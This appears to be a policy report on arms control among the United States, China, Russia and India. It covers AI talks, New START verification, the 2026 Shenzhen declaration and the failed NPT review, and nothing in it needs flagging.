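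Linkage to other disputes does the most damage to long negotiations. Suppose that talks need three years and that a dispute over Taiwan has a 20% chance of stopping them in any year. The talks then have a 51% chance of finishing without interruption. If two more disputes carry the same independent risk, the chance falls to 13%. These figures are invented, and suspended talks can resume. Small agreements that officials can finish within months face much less of this risk.

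### Whether Beijing would negotiate in good faith

McGuire, who sees the talks as a Chinese bid for American technology, expects no good faith from Beijing while it can still hope to catch up. He also doubts that it would keep a promise that nobody could verify. His best evidence is that Chinese officials at the 2024 meeting treated the American concern about runaway AI as academic. Daniel Remler, who took part for the State Department, suspects that Beijing exaggerates its lack of interest in human-level AI. Beijing has claimed to be behind in past dealings with Washington and received greater concessions, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*.

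The opposing view is that the danger has become real enough to change Chinese interests. Sullivan thinks that Xi already accepted the need for cooperation in 2023 but felt little urgency, and that this has since changed. Mythos gave Beijing a practical reason to cooperate, because a model that can break into banks and government databases threatens China whether an American agency uses it or a criminal steals it. Keeping such models from terrorists also gives neither government an advantage over the other.

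Events since May 2026 count somewhat against the strongest version of McGuire's argument. China agreed to government talks on AI without winning an end to chip controls, and then made a further commitment just after the United States had tightened them. But China gave up very little by making that commitment. It covers major military actions, which few commanders would hand over to a machine anyway, and no publicly known terms provide for verifying it. Bessent's description is also more detailed than the Chinese record of the meeting. McGuire had predicted that neither side would give up the advantages of military AI outside nuclear weapons, and requiring a human to approve an operation does not contradict that prediction.

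Chinese sceptics can also doubt American good faith. When the US government tightens chip controls before a summit and describes safety rules as a way to spread American values, they can argue, much as McGuire does about China, that its offers are tactical.

The evidence is consistent with a Chinese government that has come to fear misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists, and perhaps loss of control, but still fears falling behind more. Such a government could honestly keep an agreement to report incidents or to stop dangerous models from reaching terrorists, and still refuse a cap on its best models. A better test of its intentions would be a measure that requires China to give something up and brings it no chips, such as letting foreign experts test a leading Chinese model before release. Washington would have to allow the same testing of an American model, and American AI companies have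 so far resisted compulsory reviews even by their own government.

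## What Russia and India would accept

Russia and India can each block agreements on dangers other than AI, though neither builds AI models that rival the best American and Chinese ones. Both also care a great deal about their status. Russia wants to remain America's nuclear equal, while India wants an equal standing that the nuclear treaties deny it.

### Russia as America's nuclear equal

Russia's economy is barely a tenth the size of China's, but its nuclear arsenal matches America's. The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Arms Control Was Eroding Long Before New START's Expiration* (2026) calls this parity Moscow's "sole trump card in great power politics". A treaty with equal limits confirms that parity, so it gives Russia status as well as safety. On 17 November 2026, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said arms control was above all a matter for Russia and the United States, as the two largest nuclear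 powers, according to the news agency RIA Novosti.

Russia has little interest in adding China to the talks. Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at the Moscow institute IMEMO, told the news site Lenta.ru in November that Russia cares far more about other nuclear powers. Peskov had named Britain and France in October, telling RIA Novosti and other reporters that talks with Washington could not ignore their arsenals. Vesti reports that Alexei Meshkov, a senior Russian senator, told a state news agency on 4 December that any new cuts should be based on a single total for the West's weapons.

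Suppose Russia and the West each accepted a limit of 3,000 warheads. France and Britain have about 595 between them, which would leave 2,405 for the United States, a fifth fewer than Russia. The Senate would be unlikely to approve that. Meshkov justified the demand by saying that the British and French arsenals grew while Russia and the United States were cutting theirs. The British and French arsenals have recently begun to grow, but they are still smaller than at the end of the Cold War. The demand may also be negotiable. Soviet negotiators made it in the 1980s talks on intermediate-range missiles, and Mikhail Gorbachev dropped it to get the 1987 treaty.

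Missile defence is probably a harder problem. Russian planners fear a first strike that destroys most of their weapons, followed by defences that stop the rest. For example, if a strike destroyed 90% of 1,500 deployed warheads, 150 would remain, and defences that stopped 80% of those would let only 30 through. No existing system could do this, but Russia has to plan decades ahead. President Trump's Golden Dome project aims to defend the whole United States, partly with interceptors in space. An analysis published by the Russian International Affairs Council predicts that Moscow and Beijing will respond well before the system is ready in the mid-2030s. An article in War on the Rocks predicts a fairly cautious Russian response, aimed at remaining a nuclear peer and insuring against a breakthrough in American defences. Russia would therefore probably want limits on defences in return for deep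 cuts, and Trump would have to give up part of Golden Dome, one of his favourite projects.

### What Moscow can block

Russia can use its veto in the UN Security Council to block both new rules and the enforcement of old ones. In March 2024 its veto ended the work of the UN experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea's nuclear programme. A month later it vetoed a resolution against putting nuclear weapons in space. China abstained both times, so Russia was willing to act alone. Russia can also block agreement in any forum that works by consensus. In 2022 it was the only country to reject the final document of a conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because of passages about the Ukrainian nuclear plant its troops had occupied.

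In November 2023 President Putin withdrew Russia's ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty. He said this mirrored the United States, which had never ratified it. Russia remains a signatory and says it will not test unless the United States does, so the withdrawal changed little in practice. But it showed that Russia would give up a 23-year-old commitment to make a point about equal treatment.

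The war in Ukraine has damaged nearly every channel between Moscow and the West. Washington broke off talks on strategic stability after the invasion in February 2022, and a year later Russia suspended its participation in New START. RUSI's *Beware Russia Bearing Arms Control Gifts* points out that the Biden administration still offered several times to negotiate a successor. Russia refused, saying it could not discuss arms control while the United States was arming Ukraine. Deep Cuts' *After the New START treaty* lists the war as a main obstacle to a new agreement, along with verification and the modernisation of arsenals.

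But the war is not an absolute obstacle. In September 2025, while it continued, Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year. RUSI suspects that the offer would have constrained the United States more and freed Russian money for other weapons. That may be true, but states usually propose limits that suit them, and it does not show that the United States would have lost by accepting. Russia also refused closer checks before the 2022 invasion. In 2020 it turned down an American proposal for new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

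Meetings can give Russia status before it concedes anything. Putin met Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, and their joint statement did not mention Ukraine. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute said afterwards that Putin had "gained credibility and escape from pariah status" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

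### When Russia accepted American help

The best example of Russian cooperation is the Nunn-Lugar programme, which paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. The US Congress created it in December 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, and at first allowed it up to $400 million a year from the defence budget.

About 3,400 Soviet strategic warheads were then outside Russia.

| Country | Strategic warheads, late 1991 | Last warheads left for Russia |
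|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | About 1,900 | June 1996 |
| Kazakhstan | About 1,400 | April 1995 |
| Belarus | About 80 | November 1996 |

By 2013 the programme had helped deactivate more than 7,600 strategic warheads across the former Soviet Union and destroy more than 900 long-range missiles and 33 missile submarines. Deactivating a warhead means removing it from its missile or bomber. Russia dismantled warheads itself, without American inspectors watching.

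These terms suited Moscow because it was short of money and feared losing control of weapons, and because the programme left Russia as the only nuclear power among the former Soviet republics. Russia also kept its most sensitive work secret. The United States helped to build a store for bomb material at Mayak, in the Urals, but the two governments never settled how Americans could check its contents.

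In October 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the agreement in its existing form. Higher oil revenues allowed it to pay for the work itself, and officials disliked the access the agreement gave Americans and the terms that protected American contractors from liability. A narrower arrangement replaced it in June 2013. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and the West imposed sanctions, Moscow ended most of the remaining work on securing nuclear material in Russia.

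The programme's success depended on Russian weakness, so it is a poor model for bargaining with Russia today. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has also made similar bargains harder to reach with other states. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders when it gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory. Ukraine had never had full control of those weapons, but other states may still conclude that such promises are worth little.

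### India and the 1967 cut-off

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a state as a nuclear power only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China did so in 1964, but India would have to join as a non-nuclear state, which would now mean disarming while China kept its weapons. Indian governments of all parties have called this discriminatory and refused to join.

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974 and called the test a peaceful explosion. It had made the plutonium in a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful use. The test led exporting countries to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts nuclear trade. In May 1998 India carried out five more nuclear explosions and declared itself a nuclear power. Pakistan tested its own weapons later that month.

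India opposed the test ban for similar reasons. In 1996 it blocked the treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, because the text set no date for the nuclear powers to disarm. Other states took the text to the UN General Assembly and adopted it there, but the treaty still cannot enter into force unless India ratifies it.

Since 2003 India's official doctrine has promised no first use, meaning that it will use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack, with an exception for a major biological or chemical attack. In 2019 the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said that future policy would depend on circumstances, so Pakistan has reason to doubt the promise. China has made a stricter promise, which in principle gives the two countries a basis for an agreement. But in 2024 China proposed a no-first-use treaty only among the five recognised nuclear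 powers, which exclude India. China also avoids nuclear talks with India that might imply recognising it as a nuclear power.

The 2008 civil nuclear deal is the best guide to what India would accept. Under US pressure, the Nuclear Suppliers Group allowed its members to sell India nuclear fuel and reactors. In return, India agreed to let international inspectors into 14 of its 22 reactors and repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons. It kept the other eight reactors for military or other purposes, and it has not tested a weapon since 1998. India will thus accept inspections that exclude its weapons if it gets technology and recognition in return.

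The exception let India import uranium, so it could also save more of its own for weapons. Pakistan sought the same treatment and did not get it, and since 2009 it has blocked talks in Geneva on a treaty to end the production of bomb material. An exception for one state can therefore make its neighbour less willing to accept a rule.

India's absence from the Shenzhen summit raised the question of its rank again. Outlook India's *Trump-Xi-Putin Summit 2026* (2026) reports that the Indian government was waiting for details and that the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi questioned the country's absence. Hindustan Times' *Shenzhen* (2026) notes that the three powers offered no support for a permanent Indian seat on the Security Council. The headline of The New Indian Express' editorial *Shenzhen Declaration carves clear tasks for middle powers like India* (2026) places India among the middle powers,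 a step below the great powers.

### The chain from Washington to Islamabad

American forces affect Pakistan's indirectly, through their effect on China and then India. Chinese experts often blame American forces for China's build-up. As China builds up, India has to consider whether its own weapons could survive a Chinese attack and reach Chinese cities. India has developed the Agni-V missile, which has a range of more than 5,000 km, and tested it with several warheads in March 2024. It has also put nuclear missiles on submarines.

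Pakistan cannot assume that these weapons are meant only for China. It has built the Shaheen-III missile, which can reach all of India, and tested a missile designed to carry several warheads past Indian defences. It also has nuclear missiles with a range of about 60 km to stop an invasion by India's larger army, so part of its arsenal would exist whatever China did. In December 2024 an American official, Jon Finer, warned that Pakistan was working on missiles that could eventually hit the United States as well.

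If India and Pakistan kept their arsenals at the present ratios to China's, a Chinese arsenal of 1,000 warheads would lead to about 306 Indian and 274 Pakistani ones, a total of 220 more than they have now. But between 2015 and 2026, their arsenals grew proportionally less than China's. SIPRI's estimates rose from about 260 to 620 warheads for China, from 100 to 190 for India, and from 110 to 170 for Pakistan. The chain of responses from China to India to Pakistan is clearer in the kinds of missile each country builds than in the number of warheads.

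A cap on Indian and Pakistani forces would be difficult to agree because India would not want to limit forces it needs against China, and Pakistan would not accept a limit that let India keep them. China has shown little sign of arming against India, so it would gain little by joining the cap.

### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India struck what it called terrorist camps in Pakistan. Both sides then attacked military targets with drones and missiles. On 10 May, India hit air bases including Nur Khan, which is close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

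The Indian and Pakistani armies' heads of operations have had a telephone hotline for decades. By the Indian account, the Indian general tried to use it after the first strikes to say the strikes were limited, but Pakistan replied that it would retaliate. On the afternoon of 10 May his Pakistani counterpart called, and they agreed to stop firing within about an hour and a half. The hotline was useful once both governments wanted to stop, but it did not prevent the three days of escalation before that. American officials had also been calling both capitals. Trump claimed credit for the ceasefire and Pakistan thanked him, while India insists that the two armies settled it themselves.

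A channel is also useless if governments don't use it. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan and took two days to acknowledge it publicly. Pakistan complained that India had not used the hotline. Some routine measures have been more reliable. Every January since 1992, including in January 2026, the two governments have exchanged lists of nuclear sites that they promise not to attack.

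Pakistan responded to the fighting by announcing a new conventional missile force in August 2025. Such missiles let it retaliate without using nuclear weapons, but an opponent under attack may not be able to tell whether an incoming missile carries a nuclear warhead.

### The New Delhi AI summit

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and the first held in a developing country. The Bletchley meeting focused on the dangers of the most advanced models. India organised its summit around "People, Planet and Progress", aimed to spread the benefits of AI, and made safety the subject of one of seven working groups.

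By 21 February, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the summit's declaration, including China and the United States, which had refused to sign the declaration of the previous summit, in Paris. Signing committed the United States to little this time, because the measures were voluntary and set no limits on dangerous models. They included wider access to AI resources and a shared collection of tools for testing AI. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios repeated that the United States rejects global governance of AI.

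Scientists and company leaders gave catastrophic risk more attention than governments did. For the summit, a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had prepared a safety report that covered biological misuse and loss of control. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the world might need a body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency. But the companies' joint commitments concerned sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages.

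India showed at the summit that it can bring rivals and poorer countries together, though it got them to agree partly by leaving out the questions that divide them most. It also used the summit to join Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals for AI. India seems to want computing power, investment and a say in the rules much more than it wants limits on frontier AI.

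### Military AI and biological weapons

Russia and India both resist binding rules on autonomous weapons. In December 2023 they were two of the four countries that voted against a UN resolution expressing concern about such weapons, which 152 countries supported. Both say that existing humanitarian law is enough and that a treaty would be premature. India also did not join the roughly 60 countries that endorsed voluntary principles on military AI in Seoul in 2024, though its armed forces have adopted guidelines for evaluating whether AI systems are trustworthy. India's disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours give it a strong reason not to rule out autonomous weapons. Russia has been using increasingly automated drones in Ukraine and is unlikely to give them up during the war.

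India takes the opposite position on biological weapons. It wants a legally binding system to verify the ban, negotiated by all the parties and applied equally to each. Its record on chemical weapons suggests it is sincere. India declared a stockpile when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and finished destroying it under international inspection in 2009. But inspectors would find it much harder to check laboratories, and India's support for verifying the biological weapons ban has not been tested by an actual visit.

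Russia also says it favours a binding agreement, but its record makes this hard to believe. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the ban on such weapons. Russia completed the destruction of its declared chemical weapons in 2017, and the next year Britain accused it of poisoning a former spy with a nerve agent. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine and asked the Security Council to investigate. Only China voted with Russia, and India abstained.

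### Whether both are indispensable

The answer depends on whether a state could cause the catastrophe while the others kept their promises, so it differs for each danger.

| | Russia | India |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Yes | Yes for a war in southern Asia, but so is Pakistan |
| Engineered pathogens | Yes for a ban on state weapons | Yes for rules on laboratories, like many other countries |
| Advanced AI, late 2026 | No for limits on the best models | No for limits on the best models |

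Nobody can meaningfully limit the largest nuclear arsenals without Russia. The United States, Russia and China could limit theirs without India, and leaving India out would probably be easier in the short term. But an agreement in the new three-country format, which Hindustan Times' *What the Shenzhen trilateral signalled, and what it didn’t* (2026) calls "G3-style", would do little to stop a war between India and Pakistan.

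With pathogens, a careless laboratory in a smaller country could be just as dangerous as one in a great power, so the usual argument for great-power coordination puts too much weight on great-power status. Russia matters because it has military laboratories and a stock of smallpox virus, and India because its laboratories are loosely regulated and its huge vaccine industry could supply much of the world in a pandemic.

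A limit on frontier AI could begin with the United States and China, as long as training the best models requires chips and data centres that they control. Western restrictions on chips have held Russia back, but it can run open Chinese models and might steal better ones. Russia could help by promising to keep humans in control of its nuclear weapons. The limit may need India's participation sooner than Russia's. American companies plan to spend tens of billions of dollars on data centres in India, and if those become large enough to train frontier models, inspectors will need India's permission to enter them.

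## Limiting nuclear weapons and checking the limits

The United States and the Soviet Union reached nuclear agreements most easily when neither had to give up weapons or admit inspectors. They took decades to move from exchanging messages to letting each other count warheads. Today no treaty limits the size of the American or Russian arsenal.

### From a teleprinter to scrapped missiles

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. Partly to save time, Nikita Khrushchev used the radio to announce his final decision to withdraw the missiles. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline. They used written messages because these gave each side time to think and left less room for mistranslation. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship by mistake during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, President Johnson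 used the hotline to explain to Moscow why American aircraft were heading for the area.

The hotline was cheap and needed no verification. But a hotline can help prevent only wars that would start from a misunderstanding, and only if both sides are willing to talk. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

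In August 1963 the two superpowers and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had hoped to ban all tests but could not agree on inspections. Underground explosions can look like earthquakes on a seismograph, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year, while Khrushchev would accept no more than three. The negotiators left out underground tests, which let each side check the treaty from a distance, and they finished it in less than two weeks. Radioactive fallout dropped sharply, but the superpowers went on testing underground, where about three-quarters of the world's 2,000 or so nuclear tests have taken place.

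The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 mainly restricted countries other than the United States and the Soviet Union. Both powers feared a world with many nuclear-armed states, and Moscow especially feared a nuclear-armed West Germany. In August 1967 they presented identical drafts of the treaty to the disarmament conference in Geneva. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that members without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to bombs. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do, partly because of the treaty, though alliances and the cost of a bomb programme also held countries back.

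The superpowers found it harder to limit their own missiles. Their first agreements on long-range missiles, in the 1970s, relied on satellites and other ways of observing from outside the other side's territory. Since the 1980s, treaties have also required data exchanges, notifications and on-site inspections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846, while inspectors from the other side watched.

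A complete ban is easier to check than a ceiling, because a single banned missile proves a violation. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned a whole class of missiles, but the right to inspect under it ended in 2001. When the United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile, Russia denied it, and there were no inspections to help settle the matter. The United States also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles, and it left the treaty in 2019.

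### How New START was checked

New START, which took effect in 2011, set three limits, and the United States and Russia both met them by the February 2018 deadline. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START* gives Russia's declared totals four years later.

| What the treaty limited | Limit | Russia, 1 March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed long-range missiles and bombers | 700 | 526 |
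| Warheads on deployed missiles, plus one for each deployed bomber | 1,550 | 1,474 |
| Missile launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 761 |

A launcher is a silo, a submarine's missile tube or a vehicle that fires a missile. The limit of 800 was meant to prevent a breakout, in which one side quickly loads spare missiles into empty launchers. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, so 50 bombers that could each carry 16 weapons counted as 50 warheads instead of 800. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, a bomber can carry 16 to 20 weapons, but both countries normally keep these in storage, so inspectors would have found nothing to count.

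Verification worked in several steps:

1. Twice a year, each side declared its totals and the number of warheads on missiles at each base.
2. Between declarations, each side notified the other when a missile, launcher or bomber moved or changed status. Every missile and bomber had its own identifying number. Russia also gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk, so that American satellites could watch for it.
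3. Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten were at bases with deployed weapons, and eight were at places that held only non-deployed ones.
4. At a missile base, the hosts first declared how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, but the number had to be clear.
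5. A joint commission met twice a year to discuss problems.

The two sides carried out 328 inspections in all and had exchanged 21,727 notifications by early 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. That is almost six notifications a day. They were allowed 36 inspections a year between them, or 324 over the first nine years, so they used practically every one until the pandemic stopped inspections in 2020. The previous treaty allowed 28 inspections a year, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that each New START inspection could gather more information.

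Counting the warheads on a few randomly chosen missiles, out of hundreds, is much better at catching large violations than small ones. Suppose a country secretly puts extra warheads on 10% of its missiles. Ten inspections of one missile each have a 65% chance of finding at least one overloaded missile, and 30 inspections over three years have a 96% chance. If the country overloads only 1% of its missiles, the chances fall to 10% and 26%. Missing small violations is usually acceptable, because a few extra warheads among 1,550 would make little military difference.

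### Warheads in storage

Long-range missiles are big, come from a few known factories and need launchers that satellites can usually find. A warhead without its missile is harder to track because it can fit in a van and be stored in almost any guarded building, and satellites can't count the warheads inside a bunker.

New START did not limit or track warheads once they were removed from deployed launchers. Its limit of 1,550 covered less than half of either country's usable warheads. It also left out Russia's short-range warheads, which the 1991 initiatives reduced but no treaty has limited. Stored warheads make it possible for a country to exceed the limit quickly, which is known as breakout. For example, a country with 400 missiles that each carry one warhead but have room for three could add 800 warheads without building any new missiles.

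Even inspectors inside a bunker would struggle to tell whether a sealed container held a real warhead or a dummy. Radiation measurements could distinguish the two, but detailed ones would also reveal secrets of the weapon's design. One possible solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement and shows only whether the object passes. Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such equipment from 1996 to 2002, but no treaty has yet used it to count warheads. Both sides would have to trust that the device would neither pass a fake nor reveal design secrets.

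### How New START ended

Inspections under New START stopped in spring 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to let them resume in 2022, complaining that sanctions and travel restrictions denied its own inspectors equal access. That November it called off a meeting of the joint commission. On 31 January 2023 the US State Department reported that it could no longer certify Russian compliance. Three weeks later President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation, and on 28 February it stopped sending data and notifications. The United States then withheld its data and, from June, its notifications.

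Some older safeguards survived. The US State Department (2023) said that the United States was still notifying Russia of missile launches and major exercises under agreements from 1988 and 1989. These notices reduce the risk that one side mistakes a test for an attack, but they do not help anyone count warheads.

Even without inspections or Russian data, the United States had high confidence that Russia had not greatly exceeded the limits in 2024, according to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). But it thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of the year. American intelligence could therefore still rule out a large violation but not a small one, much as the sampling example would suggest. This confidence would probably have declined as the last Russian declarations grew older.

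In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the parties had already used, so an informal pledge was the quickest way to keep the limits. In January 2026 President Trump told the *New York Times*, "If it expires, it expires", and said he wanted other countries in a better agreement. The treaty expired on 5 February. Hours later Trump turned down Putin's offer, calling the treaty "badly negotiated" and "grossly violated" (DW, 2026). He wanted experts to work on a new, modernised treaty instead.

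Trump was right that Russia had broken the rules on inspections and data, although the State Department had found no large breach of the limits themselves. There was also a reasonable case against Putin's offer, which included no inspections and did not address China's build-up or Russia's short-range weapons. But the United States could have accepted it for a year while negotiating something better, and left if Russia exceeded the limits. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that favours disarmament, wrote in December that the United States was still not negotiating with either Russia or China. Trump gave up limits that Russia said it would keep, and got nothing in their place.

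### Why China's permitted number comes out as zero

Critics of limits agreed only with Russia argue that an American arsenal equal to Russia's leaves nothing to deter China. Taken literally, this means that the United States needs at least as many weapons as Russia and China combined. Russia wants at least as many as the United States. If U, R and C are the numbers allowed to the United States, Russia and China, the demands are:

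- U must be at least R + C.
- R must be at least U.

If the American limit must be at least as high as the Russian and Chinese limits combined, and the Russian limit must be at least as high as the American one, then China's limit must be zero. This is true however high the limits are set, so allowing bigger arsenals would not help. Moscow also wants to count British and French weapons on the Western side, which makes the problem worse. If Russia must match the American total plus about 595 British and French warheads, the demands cannot all be met, because China's limit would have to be about minus 595.

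The governments can therefore reach an agreement only if at least one of them relaxes its demand. The table shows some possibilities, using New START's limit of 1,550 warheads for the United States and China's present total of about 620. The parties would first have to agree to count the same kinds of warhead, since New START counted only deployed warheads and China's total includes those in storage.

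| What changes | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington accepts equality with each rival separately | 1,550 | 1,550 | 620 |
| Moscow accepts fewer than Washington | 1,550 | 930 | 620 |
| Washington counts a quarter of China's warheads, and Moscow accepts 10% fewer than Washington | 1,550 | 1,395 | 620 |

Russia is very unlikely to accept a limit of 930 warheads, and even 1,395 would be hard for it to accept, because equality with the United States is the main source of its status. Washington's demand is easier to relax, because deterrence depends on how many weapons survive an attack, not on matching the enemies' combined total. If Russia and China attacked together and destroyed 60% of 1,550 American warheads, the United States would still have 620, enough to hit each attacker with 310.

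This reasoning is weaker if the United States wants to destroy its enemies' missiles as well as retaliate. Aiming two warheads at each of 300 Chinese silos, for example, takes 600 warheads, and every new silo adds two more. An American president would have to decide that the ability to retaliate is enough, or at least that the United States doesn't need to be able to destroy both rivals' missiles at once. Many American planners would resist that decision.

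Washington and Moscow could also leave China out of the treaty at first and include a clause that lets either of them exceed the limits if China's arsenal passes an agreed number. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 had a similar clause for warships built by countries outside it. A clause on China's arsenal would protect the United States against a much larger Chinese force without requiring China's consent. It would also give China a reason to stay below the number, though China might treat the number as permission to build up to it.

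China's demand may have softened. Trump told Fox News on 19 November that China would stop building if the United States cut 2,000 weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). That is a cut of about 40%, less than half of what China's 2020 demand would now require. The roughly 1,340 American warheads already retired and awaiting dismantlement could make up two-thirds of it, if China agreed to count them. Trump called such a reduction "a hard thing" to do. China has not publicly confirmed the offer, so the evidence is weak, but American officials could easily ask whether it is real.

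In *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Kimball instead proposes a freeze, in which the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain would stop enlarging their nuclear forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers. A freeze avoids the arithmetic above because the countries would not have to agree on the right ratio. But it would hold China at about an eighth of the American total, the sort of permanent inferiority China fears. Satellites could check much of the freeze on missiles and bombers, but checking the promise about warheads would require inspections that China has never accepted.

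### The Shenzhen declaration

Xi, Putin and Trump met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and issued a joint statement, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). In the last of its four points, the leaders repeated that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised talks between their countries on reducing nuclear risks and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The other three points concern reform of the United Nations, the supply of refined petroleum, and the powers of the International Criminal Court.

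The declaration doesn't limit weapons, set a date for the dialogue or provide for verification. It doesn't mention nuclear testing, or human control of nuclear launches, which Xi and President Biden endorsed in 2024. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) points out that the declaration also leaves out Ukraine, Iran and Taiwan, the disputes most likely to bring the three countries into conflict.

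Kimball calls the nuclear promises "useful but woefully insufficient". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on the sentence about nuclear war in 1985. The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises repeated it in January 2022 and also affirmed the goal of a world without nuclear weapons, which the Shenzhen declaration omits. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month and later threatened to use nuclear weapons, so repeating the sentence has done little to restrain anyone. The five powers have held talks on nuclear risks since 2010 but have not agreed on any limits.

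The day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the meeting might become a starting point. But he saw no grounds for saying that arms control negotiations would begin soon, either with the United States alone or with China as well, Lenta.ru reported. According to Kommersant, he added that it would be rash to treat stability as a matter of nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapon were appearing. Russia has long used this argument to bring missile defences and accurate conventional weapons into the talks. A month earlier, he had told RIA Novosti that Russia and the United States had no arms control dialogue apart from occasional meetings at other events.

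There are two more hopeful signs. The five-power talks have never involved heads of state, and officials may take a dialogue more seriously if their leaders have promised it. In remarks Xinhua released before the meeting, Xi also did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. Governments sometimes drop a condition quietly before they change a policy, but Xi may have left it out simply because this was a short statement for a summit he was hosting. The first test will be whether the three governments name negotiators and set a date.

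### The Non-Proliferation Treaty review

Members of the NPT normally review it every five years. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, which had been under international inspection. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the final draft to a decision because he knew it would fail.

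The five recognised nuclear powers argued about each other's weapons throughout the conference, but they worked together to remove passages from the draft that would have committed them to specific steps to reduce the number and role of their weapons. They also dropped any commitment to resume arms talks urgently, leaving only a call for "constructive dialogue" in the final version. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure to this resistance as well as to the war with Iran.

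The treaty remains in force, and its inspections continue whether or not a review succeeds. The three failed reviews make it harder for the nuclear powers to argue that they are keeping their side of the bargain, but they do not show that countries are about to leave the treaty. Viet called the latest failure "disastrous" for the treaty system. India is outside the treaty and has no part in the reviews. The next review is in 2031.

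### A suspected ten-ton explosion

The American delegation used the conference to repeat its accusation that China secretly carried out a nuclear test in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its former test site. The alleged explosion had the force of ten tons of conventional explosive, about 1/1,500 the force of the Hiroshima bomb. China denies the accusation. The 1996 test ban treaty forbids any explosion that produces a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small, but an explosion this small is hard to identify from a distance.

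The treaty's worldwide sensor network is already working, and Kimball says in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that it performs better than the negotiators expected. Data on the 2020 event from this network and other civilian seismic networks are inconclusive. A very small nuclear explosion may escape detection, or look like a chemical explosion or an earthquake. Short-notice inspections of the site might settle whether a nuclear explosion took place, but the treaty allows them only after it takes effect, and nine countries have prevented that by not ratifying it.

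Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, argued at the United Nations on 8 October that the system cannot verify a complete ban on nuclear tests. He also repeated a disputed US assessment that Russia had secretly tested weapons. The US mission called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". Yeaw's argument about verification has merit for the smallest explosions, but the United States has helped keep the treaty's inspections from starting.

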